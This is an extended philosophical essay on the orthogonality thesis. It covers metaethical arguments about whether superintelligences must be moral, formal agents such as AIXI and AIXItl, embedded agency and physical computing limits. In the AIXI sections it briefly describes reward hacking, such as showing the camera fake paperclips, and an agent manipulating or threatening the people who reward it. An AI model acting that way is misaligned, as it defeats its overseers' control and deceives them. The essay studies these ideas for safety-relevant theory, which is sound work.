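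A better measure of the evidence is how likely the agent would be to seem conceivable if it were impossible. That likelihood depends on why it would be impossible. As an illustration, suppose you begin 50% confident that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is possible. You think there is a 25% chance that it is impossible because of a shallow contradiction that careful people would usually notice, and a 25% chance that it is impossible for a deep reason that hardly anyone would notice. If it is possible, it is certain to seem conceivable. If there is a shallow contradiction, it has a 5% chance of still seeming conceivable after years of scrutiny, and if there is a deep reason, a 90% chance.

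You then learn that the agent still seems conceivable. By Bayes' theorem, your confidence that it is possible should rise to about 68%. The probability of a shallow contradiction falls to under 2%, while that of a deep reason rises slightly, to about 31%. Almost all the remaining doubt is about a deep reason, and continuing to find the agent conceivable would do very little to reduce it. A necessary link between understanding moral truths and caring about them would be a deep reason, since people could overlook it until they found the argument that establishes it.

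## Moral knowledge that motivates, as a hidden impossibility

The most developed proposal for a deep reason of this kind comes from metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral judgments are and whether any are objectively true. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) raised it as one of four challenges to the standard theory of what advanced AIs would want, but he thought none of the four was conclusive.

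If there are objective truths about what is right, a superintelligence would presumably find them out. If nobody can judge that they ought to do something without feeling some pull towards doing it, the superintelligence would feel that pull too, and it would no longer want only paperclips. To show that the agent is impossible, and not just unlikely, each step has to hold of necessity:

1. Necessarily, there are objective moral truths, and according to some of them a superintelligence ought to do something other than maximize paperclips.
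2. Necessarily, a superintelligence knows these truths and judges that it ought to act on them.
3. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. Therefore, necessarily, a superintelligence is motivated to do something other than maximize paperclips.

Step 3 is motivational internalism, which internalists consider a necessary truth. People who believe in objective moral truths usually think the basic ones are necessary too. Whether it is wrong to open a particular door depends on what is behind it, but if torturing someone for fun is wrong, it is hard to see how different physics could have made it acceptable. If step 2 is also necessary, no possible world, whatever its laws of nature, contains a superintelligent paperclip maximizer, so the metaphysical and nomological readings would both fail. The coherence reading might survive, because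 morality is not part of the thin definition of intelligence.

The argument needs each "necessarily" to refute more than the nomological reading. If superintelligences learned moral truths only because some law of nature ensured it, other possible worlds would contain superintelligences that never learn them. Häggström comes close to this law-based version in his 2021 paper, where he calls the combination of views he needs the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He writes that if it were true, we would live in a beautifully benign universe, whose laws of nature guarantee that anything intelligent enough will strive for the good.

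Some versions are weaker still. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, a forum post, assumes only that intelligence is causally correlated with having true moral beliefs, and concludes that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. A correlation allows exceptions, and a note to the post acknowledges that the argument does not work against Yudkowsky's weak form of the thesis, which says that some possible design is a paperclip maximizer.

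There is also a gap in step 1. If the only moral duty is not to harm others, a machine alone in a lifeless universe could turn every rock into paperclips without doing wrong. The argument rules out such a machine only if it also has some other duty there, such as creating happy beings, or if judging that it ought to spare people *if there were any* already gives it a second goal. So whether the argument applies to every possible world depends on what the moral truths are.

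If the argument succeeds, it rules out far more goals than maximizing paperclips. Häggström credits Armstrong with observing that the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order are extremes. Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence that revised its goals over time could settle on almost any goal, while under the Tall Order it could settle only on the one that morality prescribes, which might not suit us. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of a case where the true morality is to maximize pleasure, so a superintelligence converts matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

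### How many philosophers accept the premises

In a 2024 reply to Häggström, Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and 25.88% favoured anti-realism. Internalism was favoured by 41.18% and externalism by 44.80%. Externalism is the view that someone can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being at all motivated to do it. The survey had no question on moral skepticism, the view that moral truths are unknowable, but Dung says this view plays only a minor role in current debates.

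Each view has respectable support, but the argument needs both. If the views were statistically independent, about 27% of metaethicists would hold both. Dung warns that the figures do not show correlations between views, and thinks realists are clearly more likely to be externalists. If so, the real share is probably below 27%. It could be as low as 7%, the smallest overlap the percentages allow if the same people answered both questions.

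The tension between moral realism and the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate is not surprising. If a moral judgment is a belief about a fact that holds whatever anyone wants, it is puzzling that the belief must motivate everyone who has it, since beliefs about facts such as the tides do not. If the judgment instead expresses an attitude, its link to motivation is easy to explain, but there may then be no objective moral truth for a superintelligence to discover. Counting how many people hold both views cannot settle whether both are true, but it does show that someone persuaded of moral realism still needs a case for the rest of the argument.

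### Some motivation and enough motivation

*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines internalism as a necessary link between a sincere moral judgment and "at least a minimal motivation". A smoker who thinks they ought to quit and feels a twinge of reluctance while lighting up has enough motivation to meet that definition.

A machine with the equivalent of a twinge might value a human life at a thousandth of a paperclip. It would not strictly be a paperclip maximizer, because paperclips would not be its only final goal. So even minimal internalism, together with the other premises, would rule out a pure paperclip maximizer, along with any other agent whose final goals leave morality out. But this machine would behave almost exactly like a pure maximizer, and a defender of the thesis could reasonably say that "more or less any final goal" allows for the difference.

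Häggström sees that he needs a stronger internalism, on which any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the true morality is compelled to act in accordance with it. Philosophers usually mean something much weaker by internalism, so the 41% in the survey does not count as support for his version. Many internalists do not accept even an unqualified link between moral judgment and minimal motivation. Eggers explains in *Unconditional motivational internalism and Hume's lesson* that critics pointed to people whose moral motivation fails because of depression or weakness of will. The popular response was to make the link conditional, so that a moral judgment motivates anyone who is psychologically normal, or practically rational, or virtuous. Eggers thinks philosophers gave up the unconditional version too soon.

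Dung points out that a superintelligence might not meet the conditional internalist's condition for moral judgments to motivate. This is obvious if the condition is virtue or human psychological normality. It is less obvious for practical rationality, because a superintelligence is supremely rational in the instrumental sense. But conditional internalists who say that rational people act on their moral judgments usually mean more by rationality than choosing good means. The same difficulty arises in the notes to *If Moral Realism is true*, which suggest that for an *ideally* rational agent, judging something wrong gives a decisive reason not to adopt it as a final goal. The notes also make a more modest claim, that the moral judgments of *sufficiently* rational agents produce a motivation that other motivations can outweigh, and acknowledge that this would not guarantee good behaviour. The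 stronger claim would be enough if ideal rationality included acting on decisive reasons, but nothing in the thin definition of intelligence makes a superintelligence ideally rational in that way.

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) is more sympathetic to the idea that machines could discover morality. She compares moral truths to theorems, which are the same for humans, AIs and extraterrestrials, and concludes that if moral realism is true, humans and AIs have a "decent chance" of sharing values. But she insists that recognizing an obligation does not necessitate acting on it. We can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and she thinks we deserve praise and blame only because we can.

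### Hume's theory and how the thesis could survive without it

David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Believing that it is raining leads you to take an umbrella only if you want to stay dry. On this view, now called the Humean theory of motivation, a paperclip maximizer could learn every moral truth and keep making paperclips, unless it already wanted to do what is right. Bostrom notes that the theory supports the orthogonality thesis, because it rules out beliefs that would necessarily motivate any agent intelligent enough to acquire them.

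Defenders of the thesis often rely on something like Hume's theory without arguing for it. Dung, like Häggström, argues that a paperclip maximizer would rarely end up with more paperclips by changing its goal, and concludes that it would have no motive to change even if it were better than anyone at moral reasoning. This assumes that a consideration can motivate the machine only by serving a goal it already has. Someone who thinks moral beliefs motivate by themselves rejects that assumption, so it matters whether the thesis depends on it.

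Bostrom describes three ways it could. One is that the agent has a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs make it want. Such a desire could outweigh a minimal or even a fairly strong moral motivation, but not Häggström's kind, which by definition prevails over every other desire. Bentham's Bulldog, in the 2023 post *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, objects that developers train AIs and cannot simply write desires into them. That objection concerns practical feasibility, not whether an agent with such a desire could exist. The blogger also thinks that an agent obsessed with paperclips would see that pleasure was more worthwhile once it had experienced some, much as people have reasoned their way out of certain feelings of disgust. This would show an impossibility only if no desire could be strong enough to withstand the experience. That seems doubtful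 given how addiction affects people, such as the addict in Häggström's example of single-mindedness, who robs his mother to pay for heroin.

A highly intelligent system might also be so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire. A contributor to *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book, finds such a mind hard to imagine but grants that it may be possible. Internalism is about those who make moral judgments, so it would not apply to a system that made none. An alien system of this kind could still have a final goal on Armstrong's working definition, which depends only on the outcomes an agent reaches.

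Finally, Bostrom suggests that even an agent with unlimited intelligence could lack the beliefs that are supposed to motivate. This directly challenges step 2.

### Whether a superintelligence would know what is right

Bostrom grants, for the sake of argument, that there are objective moral facts and that anyone who fully comprehends them must act on them. He replies that an agent could still have perfect instrumental rationality while lacking some faculty that full comprehension requires. *Superintelligence 9* is inclined to accept a version of the argument from motivating beliefs, but finds this reply hard to defeat. Bostrom only has to say that intelligence may not guarantee true beliefs in the area we care about, not that superintelligences would be ignorant in general.

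*The domain of orthogonality* replies to this passage. Most plans to cover the Earth in paperclips would provoke human resistance, so an agent with such a plan has to predict what people will do. People act partly on their morals, and an agent that did not comprehend those morals would predict badly. If comprehending them compels an agent to act on them, a superintelligence cannot become good enough at thwarting us without losing the desire to thwart us. The reply makes exceptions for goals so small that nobody would notice, goals so remote that people would notice too late, and agents so powerful that human reactions make no difference.

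The weak point is the step from predicting people's moral beliefs to comprehending moral facts. An atheist can predict very accurately what a congregation will do on Good Friday. A machine could likewise know that humans call killing wrong, and which killings they will excuse, by treating this as information about humans. *The domain of orthogonality* partly concedes this by allowing that implicit knowledge of moral truths might not motivate. The exceptions are also more damaging than they look, because the metaphysical reading needs only one possible world for each pairing of intelligence and goal, and a maximizer in a universe without people would have no moral beliefs to predict.

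Bentham's Bulldog argues for step 2 more directly. A machine capable of taking over the world would have to know calculus, and would know that there can't be married bachelors. It would have worked out these facts without observing them, so it should be able to work out moral facts too. Many realists do think moral facts are similar to mathematical ones, which supports the comparison. But a mistake in calculus, like a mistake about 2 + 2, would spoil the machine's plans, while a mistake about morality need not reduce the number of paperclips it makes.

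The philosopher Richard Chappell, a moral realist, challenged Bentham's Bulldog in the comments on the post. He distinguished procedural rationality (weighing evidence and avoiding incoherence) from substantive rationality (responding correctly to the reasons there are). Intelligence corresponds roughly to procedural rationality and wisdom to substantive rationality.

When Bentham's Bulldog brought up knowledge of what is possible and necessary, Chappell answered that false views about this may turn out to be incoherent, whereas false moral views do not seem to be. He compared the space of beliefs to a spider web with many centres, each a set of beliefs as coherent and defensible as it could be. We all start somewhere on the web, and reasoning moves us along a strand towards a centre, but nothing we can see from inside distinguishes the true centre from the coherent false ones. Chappell thinks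 the truth might be forever out of reach from most starting points.

Bentham's Bulldog replied that they disagreed about what reasoning is. On his view, reasoning can lead us to deep new truths as well as put our existing beliefs in order. Someone who at first saw nothing irrational in Parfit's Tuesday-indifferent hedonist could come to see the irrationality by reflection.

Neither of them had a decisive argument, and the disagreement is an old one in epistemology. But the blogger needs a stronger claim than Chappell does. Step 2 is the claim that every possible superintelligence reaches the moral truth, wherever on the web it begins. Chappell needs to claim only that at least one possible superintelligence settles at a false centre. Even if reasoning does sometimes reveal moral truths directly, it would have to do so for every mind that plans superbly, and the blogger gives no reason to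 think that such insight is part of planning.

Bentham's Bulldog ended up making a weaker claim. Another commenter, Brendan Mooney, suggested that the issue was probability, not possibility, since nobody seemed to deny that almost any combination of intelligence and values could in principle occur. The blogger agreed. The post is therefore an argument about what superintelligences would probably be like, and does not dispute the metaphysical reading of the thesis.

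### The amoralist

Dung assumes for the sake of argument that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that the strong, unconditional form of internalism is true. He then argues that the superintelligence might still kill us.

His reply depends on the amoralist, a familiar character in the debate about internalism. The amoralist understands morality very well in theory, gives other people excellent ethical advice, and may even be a professor of moral philosophy, but feels no inclination to act morally. Dung mentions psychopaths as possible real examples. Externalists think that amoralists refute internalism. Some philosophers disagree, including Bromwich in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*.

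Internalists who hold the strong view usually allow that such people exist, but deny that they sincerely make the moral judgments they voice. On R. M. Hare's account, the amoralist uses "ought" in inverted commas, to mean roughly what other people call obligatory. On Bromwich's account, as Dung describes it, the amoralist lacks real competence with moral terms. Either way, internalism restricts which states of mind we may call moral judgments without restricting how an agent may behave.

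Dung applies this to the paperclip maximizer. We imagine a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then, without hesitating, turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies only that the machine was not making a sincere moral judgment, which Dung notes "is not comforting". The scenario itself remains possible.

Steps 1 to 3 do entail step 4. If a superintelligence necessarily makes sincere moral judgments, and such judgments necessarily motivate, then no superintelligence can be unmoved. But Dung's reply shows that internalism makes step 2 harder to believe. A superintelligence would plausibly know about morality in the way the amoral professor does, because that takes only learning and reasoning. Internalists, however, say that the professor's knowledge falls short of sincere judgment, and the shortfall has to do with motivation, not intelligence. The argument therefore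 relies on the professor's kind of knowledge to make step 2 plausible, but step 3 requires sincere judgment. Dung says he is granting that the machine would know the moral truths, but he can grant this only in the sense in which the professor knows them.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that clever human amoralists, such as psychopaths, are little evidence about superintelligence, because most people suffer from weakness of will and a fully rational AI would not. But weakness of will is failing to do what you are in some way drawn to do, and amoralists are not drawn to act morally. More self-control would only make them more effective at whatever else they wanted to do.

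Later work has tended to repeat Dung's conclusion without examining his argument for it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a paper on international relations, cites him for the point that a superintelligence might recognize moral truths and not act on them. Sekatskaya says much the same about obligations. A strong internalist could object to both that an agent completely unmoved by a moral truth or obligation has not recognized it. Dung's argument is useful because it works even if that objection is right.

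### Universalist moral internalism

A critic could respond by arguing that the link between knowledge and motivation is more than a rule about words. Yudkowsky thinks most modern internalists hold that when people call something right, they are partly claiming that it motivates them. He contrasts this with the view that knowledge of what is right must, by the definition of rightness, motivate any entity that understands it. He had not heard of a standard name for this view, so he calls it universalist moral internalism. He says that it flatly contradicts the orthogonality thesis, unlike the common kind of internalism.

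Yudkowsky lists six ways to resolve the conflict, and most of them leave the machine as dangerous as before. Among them, one can refuse to call it intelligent, as a thick definition would. One can also deny that it truly understands rightness, even though it predicts with extreme accuracy what humans will say on the subject and its mind needs no special distortion to remain unmoved. This denial is very close to Dung's reply. One can instead become a nihilist, on the grounds that a true moral argument would have to compel everyone and no argument compels a paperclip maximizer, or give up universalist internalism.

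The other two responses do cast doubt on whether the agent is possible. The reasoning that makes a paperclip maximizer seem possible might contain a hidden flaw, or such an agent might have to have a defective mind, in a way that makes it less capable. Anyone who gives either response needs to explain what the flaw or defect is. The most natural candidate is probably that nobody can fully grasp what suffering is like without wanting it to stop, and that a mind without this grasp would be missing a fact about the world. Even if that is true, missing this fact may not make the agent worse at planning. Torturers need to know what will hurt and what their victims will do to make it stop, and they seem to know this without wanting the suffering to end.

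## What AIXI and other mathematical ideal agents establish

Someone who suspects a hidden flaw in the idea of a paperclip maximizer would be more reassured by a witness, meaning an actual or constructed example of one, than by a more vivid description. The number 2, for example, is a witness for the claim that there is an even prime. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can offer something similar, because theorists have exactly defined ideally intelligent agents. From such a definition, we can work out what the agent would do and prove things about it, instead of trusting an impression that its parts fit together.

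The best-known of these agents is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

### The formula

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, pictures an agent and an environment that take turns. In each cycle the agent sends out an action and receives an input, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. It has *m* cycles in which to collect as much reward as possible, and it does not know in advance how its environment works. In cycle *k*, AIXI takes the next step of the best policy, where a policy is a complete plan for responding to any series of inputs:

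> best policy = arg max<sub>*p*</sub> ∑<sub>*q*</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup> · (*r*<sub>*k*</sub> + … + *r*<sub>*m*</sub>)

The "arg max" selects the policy *p* that maximizes the rest of the line. Each *q* is a computer program that could be running the environment. The sum includes only programs that would have produced exactly the inputs received so far, so AIXI learns by dropping programs that its experience contradicts. The length of *q* in bits is ℓ(*q*), and each extra bit halves the program's weight, so simple explanations count for more. The bracket contains the rewards that *p* would collect from now on if *q* were the true environment.

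Suppose that only two programs fit AIXI's experience, one 10 bits long and the other 12, so the shorter program has four times the weight. The left button gives a reward of 1 only if the shorter program is true, and the right button gives a reward of 5 only if the longer one is. If the longer program's weight is counted as 1, the weighted reward is 4 for left and 5 for right. AIXI therefore presses the right button, even though it will probably get no reward.

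### Rewards and goals

AIXI's formula doesn't restrict what the rewards are for. If a camera in a factory were connected to a device that sent a reward of 1 for every new paperclip the camera saw, AIXI would learn to make paperclips appear in front of the camera, and it would be extraordinarily good at it. The device could just as well count postage stamps or rescued children. This is why AIXI looks like strong evidence for the orthogonality thesis.

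AIXI is narrower evidence for the orthogonality thesis than it looks. Its reward is part of its input, so its ultimate goal is to receive high rewards. If showing its camera a film of paperclips yields more reward than making them, AIXI will show the film. Hutter accepts that a sufficiently intelligent agent may manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. But he thinks AIXI would probably resist hacking its own reward feedback, because doing so is unlikely to help it survive in the long term.

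Connecting AIXI to a different reward device does not change the agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI starts out very uncertain about both its reward function and the rest of its environment, and has to learn them. An AIXI rewarded for paperclips and an AIXI rewarded for stamps are therefore the same agent in different environments. So, strictly speaking, AIXI is an example of only one pairing, superintelligence with a final goal of getting reward. The same is true of AIQI, a universal agent that *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines in terms of the agent's own future rewards, without a model of the environment.

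Varying the final goal requires changing the formula. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the sum of rewards with a utility function that scores whole histories of actions and inputs. They prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function. Continuous here means roughly that events far enough in the future make hardly any difference to the score.

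Some goals fail this test. In one of their examples, the agent gets a single reward, the first time it takes a certain action, and the reward is 1 − 1/*t* if it acts at step *t*. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but waiting forever yields none, so no policy is best. An undiscounted count of paperclips over an endless future isn't continuous either, so this kind of paperclip maximizer would have to give less weight to paperclips in the distant future. I think "more or less any final goal" allows for exceptions like these, because an agent can do very well even when no policy is best. In the first example, an agent that acts at step one million gets a reward within a millionth of the limit.

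A score for histories differs from a score for states of the world, because two worlds that give the agent the same history get the same score even if one is full of paperclips and the other is full of convincing fakes. One can close part of this gap by setting a history's utility to the number of paperclips that an ideal reasoner would expect to exist, given the whole history. The history includes the agent's own actions, so the agent could not expect to gain by staging fakes. But this function requires a rule for counting the paperclips in whatever world a program describes, and a program is only a string of bits. Yudkowsky remarks that it would not be easy to rework AIXI to care about creating diamonds, and the lack of such a rule is presumably part of the reason. The difficulty matters less on the coherence reading. If there is a fact about how many paperclips each of these worlds contains,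 a function that gives the number exists, whether or not anyone can write it down.

### From a formula to an agent

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) lists conditions under which AIXI exists as a mathematical object: there are finitely many actions and inputs, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the weights that discount later rewards have a finite sum. The existence proof is stronger evidence that AIXI's definition is consistent than the fact that nobody has noticed a contradiction in it. Nothing could satisfy a contradictory definition, and the proof shows that something satisfies this one, provided that the underlying mathematics is consistent.

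The definition also helps answer the objection that moral knowledge necessarily motivates. If one of the programs in AIXI's sum contains a perfect moral philosopher, that program affects only AIXI's predictions about its inputs, because the formula gives moral truths no other role. Yudkowsky concludes that arguments about what all possible minds must do are "clearly false for these particular agents". A critic can again deny that this is real comprehension, but then an agent can evidently be as good as possible at getting reward without it.

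The proof, however, only gives a function that assigns an action to each history. A function does not itself act, just as the function that gives a perfect move for every chess position is not a chess player. The metaphysical reading requires a possible world in which something carries out AIXI's function.

No computer in our world could run AIXI exactly, because AIXI is incomputable. Evaluating AIXI's sum over programs exactly would require knowing which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever, and no program can work this out in every case. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm, because it is "only limit-computable". This means that a machine could keep revising its answer until the answer stopped changing, but nobody could tell when that had happened.

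A world containing AIXI would therefore need different laws of nature. Those laws might let a machine complete each step in half the time of the one before, and so finish infinitely many steps in an hour. Philosophers who agree with Shoemaker that the laws of nature are metaphysically necessary will say that no such world is possible. Others may find such a world easy to conceive of, but Benardete's grim reapers, who also fit infinitely many tasks into an hour, are easy to conceive of too, and they turn out to be contradictory.

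The thesis does not need AIXI itself, though, only something comparably intelligent. Leike and Hutter prove that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. They use a table that lists AIXI's action for every possible history of the first *k* steps. After that the agent can do anything, because discounting has made the remaining rewards negligible. Nobody could work out the entries, but a finite table is the kind of thing a world could contain, if the world were large enough. With one byte of input per step, a table for 50 steps has about 10<sup>118</sup> entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. It is also doubtful that looking up answers counts as intelligence in the thin sense, since the table neither predicts nor plans.

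### The choice of universal machine

Legg and Hutter measure an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, giving more weight to environments that shorter programs can describe. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. However, a program's length depends on the universal Turing machine that runs it. This hardly matters for pure prediction, because switching machines changes the number of errors by at most a constant, but Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee.

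Leike and Hutter's proof works for any computable policy, including doing nothing. They choose a universal machine that gives great weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward again after the first departure. An agent that follows the policy cannot discover that it is in a normal environment instead, because the two look identical until it departs from the policy. If the policy is to do nothing, AIXI with this machine keeps doing nothing unless it already expects almost no reward from doing so. Its score on an intelligence measure based on a more ordinary machine can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. There are also machines on which doing nothing counts as almost maximally intelligent. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of universal machine.

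This makes it less clear that an AIXI rewarded for making paperclips would be superintelligent, but it does not connect intelligence to any particular goal. The machine that paralyses this AIXI also paralyses one rewarded for human happiness. A defender can pick a more sensible machine. Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could insist on a machine that a reference machine can imitate with a short program, but we would then have to choose the reference machine.

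### The cost of a computable version

Hutter also defined a computable relative of AIXI, called AIXItl. It considers only programs that are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps per cycle, and it runs a contest between them:

1. Before it starts, AIXItl goes through all strings of a fixed length and keeps those that prove, of some program, that the program never overestimates its own future reward.
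2. It discards any of these programs that are longer than *l*.
3. In each cycle it runs every remaining program for up to *t* steps. Each program proposes an action and claims an expected reward, and a program that runs out of time gets a claim of zero.
4. It takes the action that comes with the highest claim.

There are 2<sup>*l*</sup> strings of *l* bits, so a cycle takes about *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup> steps. If *l* is 100 bits, which is about twelve characters of text, and *t* is one million, a cycle takes about 1.3 × 10<sup>36</sup> steps. At 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second, AIXItl would need about 40 billion years to choose one action, nearly three times the age of the universe. To choose in about a second at that speed, it would be limited to programs of 40 bits, or five characters.

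The preparation requires even more computation. If proofs can be *n* bits long, checking them takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> × 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, and Hutter notes that a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. Even if *n* were 200, the preparation would take about 2 × 10<sup>39</sup> years. Armstrong avoids this computational demand by having an ideal agent design a physically possible machine, so the agent itself doesn't have to be physically possible.

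These figures are absurdly large but finite. A world with a large and fast enough computer could contain AIXItl, so the metaphysical reading no longer has to rely on a machine that completes infinitely many steps. AIXItl also requires the same amount of computation whatever the rewards are for.

But we can't infer how well AIXItl would perform from the amount of computation it needs. It is only as good as the best program within its limits whose claims about its performance can also be justified. If no such program were any good at earning rewards for paperclips, AIXItl wouldn't be either. Hutter summarizes his theorem as a conditional, saying that if there is a computable solution to the problems of AI, then AIXItl is one. So the theorem doesn't establish that there is a bounded superintelligence with a given goal.

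### Agents inside their worlds

AIXI also differs from any real machine in being separate from its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think that the game is running him. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" and points out that they have to be larger than their environments. AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so none of those environments contains AIXI.

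AIXI cannot represent the fact that its choices come from its own computer. This is a problem for a would-be paperclip maximizer, because that computer contains metal that could become paperclips. The limitation is compatible with the metaphysical reading if there could be a world in which a mind and its surroundings are separate things that only exchange signals, roughly as Descartes thought of souls and bodies. It is not compatible with the nomological reading, because a machine that obeys our laws of nature is part of the world it acts on.

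An obvious repair, joint AIXI, has the agent predict its own actions along with its inputs. Wyeth and Hutter find that joint AIXI can fail to learn even an environment that just repeats each action back to it. But their proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and they don't know how joint AIXI would do if it picked its own.

A more promising repair uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. Such self-reference normally leads to paradox, because a program could query the device about its own output and then output the opposite. The oracle avoids this by answering at random when any definite answer would be wrong. An AIXI with such an oracle can consider environments that contain agents like itself. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so this version has an algorithm that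 gets closer to the right answer the longer it runs. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a better result than anyone has shown for the original AIXI. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, adds that an ideal predictor with this kind of oracle learns partial patterns even if the remaining bits follow no computable rule. One example is every second bit repeating the one before, which is essentially the pattern that joint AIXI can miss.

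*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that hold beliefs about whole universes that include the agents themselves. These agents are still incomputable, and they can predict one another consistently only if they all use the same oracle. The paper also leaves open how an embedded agent could improve itself by changing its decision procedure or its goals while staying faithful to its earlier goals.

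That open problem matters a great deal for the thesis, because Häggström had to assume that a paperclip maximizer's goal would be stable. AIXI's goal is stable only because AIXI is outside the world, where nothing can alter it. An agent in the world can be damaged, retrained or rewritten, sometimes by itself.

### Whether efficient agents could have any goal

Yudkowsky acknowledges that if we had only the simplest ideal agents, which cannot modify themselves, self-reflection might still lead every mind to one particular goal. In reply, he points to work on "tiling" agents, which can reason about rewriting themselves and whose preferences remain stable when they do. Their designs also leave the goal open. As of early 2017, the running time of the most advanced ones was roughly doubly exponential in the size *n* of the propositions they considered, so it grew like 2 to the power 2<sup>*n*</sup>.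 This is about 4 billion when *n* is 5, and a number with 309 digits when *n* is 10.

Yudkowsky then argues from these agents, which need impractical amounts of computing power, to agents that could run on limited computing power. He says there is "no known reason" to expect that agents maximizing worthwhile happiness have bounded versions and paperclip maximizers do not. Someone who thinks that every AI will come to value all sapient life would have to claim that these designs can be made to work out efficiently which policies protect sapient life, but never which policies lead to the most paperclips.

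This is a good reply to that critic. Protecting sapient life is a much more complicated goal than making paperclips, and it would be strange if only the more complicated goal were easy to pursue.

The argument from AIXI is weaker as a positive argument for the nomological reading. Exhaustive methods treat all goals alike because they don't exploit the features of any particular goal, so they are a poor guide to which goals an efficient agent could have. Similarly, you can find out whether two colours are enough for a map, or whether three are, by trying every colouring. But there is a very quick method for two colours, and nobody has found one nearly as quick for three.

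Yudkowsky can answer that working out how to make paperclips is not like three-colouring, since we could work out how to make them if somebody paid us. That seems right, but the agent also has to remain a paperclip maximizer while it learns and rebuilds itself. Meulemans and colleagues still treat this as an open problem whatever the goal, so the lack of a known reason why it should be harder for some goals than for others is weak evidence that no such reason exists.

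As Yudkowsky reports, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to the idea that only some goals can be stable in powerful bounded systems, perhaps because a system that retrains parts of itself can properly supervise only goals about its own sense data. This would rule out the goal of making paperclips as well as the goal of promoting human welfare, so it gives no reason to expect intelligence to bring benevolence. In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, Christiano called 99% confidence in the orthogonality thesis "clearly crazy" if the thesis means that physically possible agents with any goal can be arbitrarily efficient. He would call the thesis at least "very likely" if agents only had to be half as efficient as the best.

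AIXI Labs, a safety research group, believes that reinforcement learners with long planning horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, though it says the claim needs to be made more rigorous. If the claim is true, very capable bounded agents could pursue paperclips or almost anything else if rewarded for it. But they might also share AIXI's final goal of maximizing reward, in which case rewarding a machine for making paperclips would produce a very capable reward-seeker rather than a paperclip maximizer.

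## Compatibility with physical law: finite resources and Armstrong's designer argument

AIXI cannot run in our universe, and AIXItl could take billions of years to choose an action. Anyone who worries about real machines needs the nomological reading of the thesis, which says that the actual laws of nature allow nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal.

When Mallozzi and colleagues define physical possibility as consistency with the laws of nature, "consistent" has to mean more than free of contradiction. The laws of physics never mention water, so one could add "water is not H2O" to them without contradicting oneself, although no possible world contains such water if Kripke is right. To keep nomological possibility inside metaphysical possibility, we need a single possible world in which the laws and the proposition are both true. The nomological reading then becomes:

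> For more or less every final goal *g* and more or less every level of intelligence *i* that our laws allow, some possible world with our laws contains an agent with intelligence *i* and final goal *g*.

This leaves open how the agent came about. The laws of physics don't fix how much matter a world contains or how that matter was first arranged, so a superintelligent paperclip maximizer that formed from a cloud of atoms by an extremely unlikely accident would be enough.

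Requiring that an agent could arise from the actual past is stricter than requiring only that physical law permit it. No law forbids a moon of solid gold, but nothing in the history of our solar system was going to produce one. If the laws are deterministic, the exact past allows only one future, so the requirement has to be about pasts roughly like ours. Agents that evolve or that aliens build can still meet it. Practical feasibility is narrower still, because it depends on what people could build. Someone can therefore think that no known training method would produce a paperclip maximizer, and that no natural process would either, without denying the nomological reading.

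### A table too large to use

Imagine an agent that receives inputs of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, and responds by looking each one up in a table. For every possible input, the table lists the action that would lead to the most paperclips. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible inputs, so the table has about 10<sup>301</sup> entries. The table is finite, and a world with more room or finer-grained matter than ours could presumably contain it.

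The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated how much information our universe can hold in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002). A system's maximum entropy limits the number of bits it can store, and matter has the most entropy when all of it has turned into radiation. For the matter within our cosmic horizon, Lloyd calculated a maximum of about 10<sup>90</sup> bits, which would use every degree of freedom of every particle. Storing information in gravity as well might raise the total to 10<sup>120</sup>, though he cautions that an accurate figure requires a quantum theory of gravity. Even at one bit per entry, the table is too big by a factor of 10<sup>211</sup> on the first figure and 10<sup>181</sup> on the second. A table made of all the matter in the observable universe could handle inputs of at most about 298 bits, or 37 characters.

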